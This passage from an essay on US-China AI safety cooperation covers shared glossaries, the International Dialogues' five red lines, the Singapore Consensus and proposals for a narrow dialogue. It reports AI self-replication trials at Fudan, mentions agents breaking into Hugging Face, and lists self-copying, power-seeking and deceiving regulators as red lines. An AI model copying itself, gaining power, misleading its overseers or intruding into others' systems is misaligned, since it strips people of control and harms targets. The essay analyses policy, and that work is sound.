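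In 2015, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a glossary of key nuclear terms after work led by China. A second edition followed in 2022, which Xiao described as the result of ten years of difficult discussions. Governments wrote this glossary themselves, so it has more authority than the others. But the five have not negotiated limits on their weapons together, and no other official negotiation is known to have relied on the glossary.

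In 2011, the EastWest Institute in New York and Moscow State University published 20 cyber security definitions written jointly by American and Russian experts, including one for "cyberspace", and later added more. The two governments disagreed about what the subject covered. Russian officials prefer "information security", which can include protection from hostile ideas, while Americans usually mean the protection of computers and networks. When Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on hotlines for cyber incidents in June 2013, they avoided the dispute in their joint statement by referring to "information and communications technologies". There is no public sign that the negotiators used the experts' definitions. Despite the unresolved dispute, American officials reportedly used the channel in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election.

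Interpreters and junior officials can consult a glossary without leaving a public trace, so the lack of evidence does not prove these glossaries were useless. But the cyber hotline shows that governments can set up and use a channel without first settling the vocabulary.

### Red lines and research priorities

Scientists have also tried signing the same sentences instead of comparing definitions. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines". In summary, no AI system should:

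- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

These sentences do not depend on the word *anquan* or single out a country, and researchers can turn some of them into tests. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a model from the American company Meta had copied itself in half of their trials, and one from China's Alibaba in nine out of ten. The trials show that Chinese researchers could apply the same test to an American model and a Chinese one. They do not show that either model would escape by itself, because the team had given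 the models tools and told them to copy themselves.

Other parts of the wording are harder to apply. The statement does not define "serious" or "equivalent" harm, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents crossed the fourth line when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

In the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, more than 100 participants, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, agreed on research priorities rather than limits. The priorities were assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The participants argued that even competitors benefit from sharing some of this work, such as methods for measuring risk. A government can accept a list of research topics more easily than a ban because the list doesn't require it to give anything up.

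Governments have adopted related ideas, but there is little evidence that they took them from these statements. In Seoul, two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers proposed to identify thresholds for severe risks, though China did not sign. China's 2025 safety framework warned of systems that copy themselves. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for incident reporting, two years before the governments agreed on their channel. All these ideas were also circulating elsewhere. Singapore's government hosted the 2025 meeting and published its conclusions, but Washington and Beijing are not known to have formally adopted either the consensus or the five red lines.

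### Proposals for a narrow agenda

Xiao wrote in May 2026 that a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic, and suggested narrow topics instead, including terminology and communication about incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) later grouped the topics as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider social risks. She thought misuse was the most promising place to start, and proposed voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable. Such a list would let the governments agree on examples without first agreeing on a definition of AI security. She also wanted a technical working group and named contact points for emergencies.

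Xiao sees the obstacles as "less technical than political". She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She also criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which let Americans shape most of the discussion. Five days after her article appeared, American security agencies issued their advisory on distillation.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favours a limited scope. According to AI Safety in China, she warned against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and said China would not accept rules that the United States had written alone. Chris McGuire, the former American official, wants narrow talks alongside continued pressure on chips. They could therefore both endorse a "narrow dialogue" but disagree as soon as someone proposed a new export control.

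### Why definitions go only so far

The American experts present their definitions as interim and unofficial, and expect official policy to override them. Schneider said nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's military. The participants are still close enough to government to be useful. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and CISS carries out research for Chinese ministries. A negotiator can learn from the participants what an official is likely to mean, but cannot quote them as evidence of what a government has promised.

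Definitions can also make an agreement harder to reach. If the drafters in Lima had needed to define "human control", they might have disagreed over warning software and lost a sentence that both leaders could accept. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit their interests, though she thinks they can also learn from the contest. A joint definition would go against some of their interests, so experts have good reason to start with parallel ones.

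The entries have also fallen behind the technology and the politics. In January 2025, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. By September 2026, Xiao was reporting that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had discussed AGI in public. The American entry for "artificial intelligence" still uses a Pentagon definition from 2018, while the White House has replaced the term with "super intelligence" (SI). In the Chinese glossary, "SI" already stands for "swarm intelligence", a group of simple units working together.
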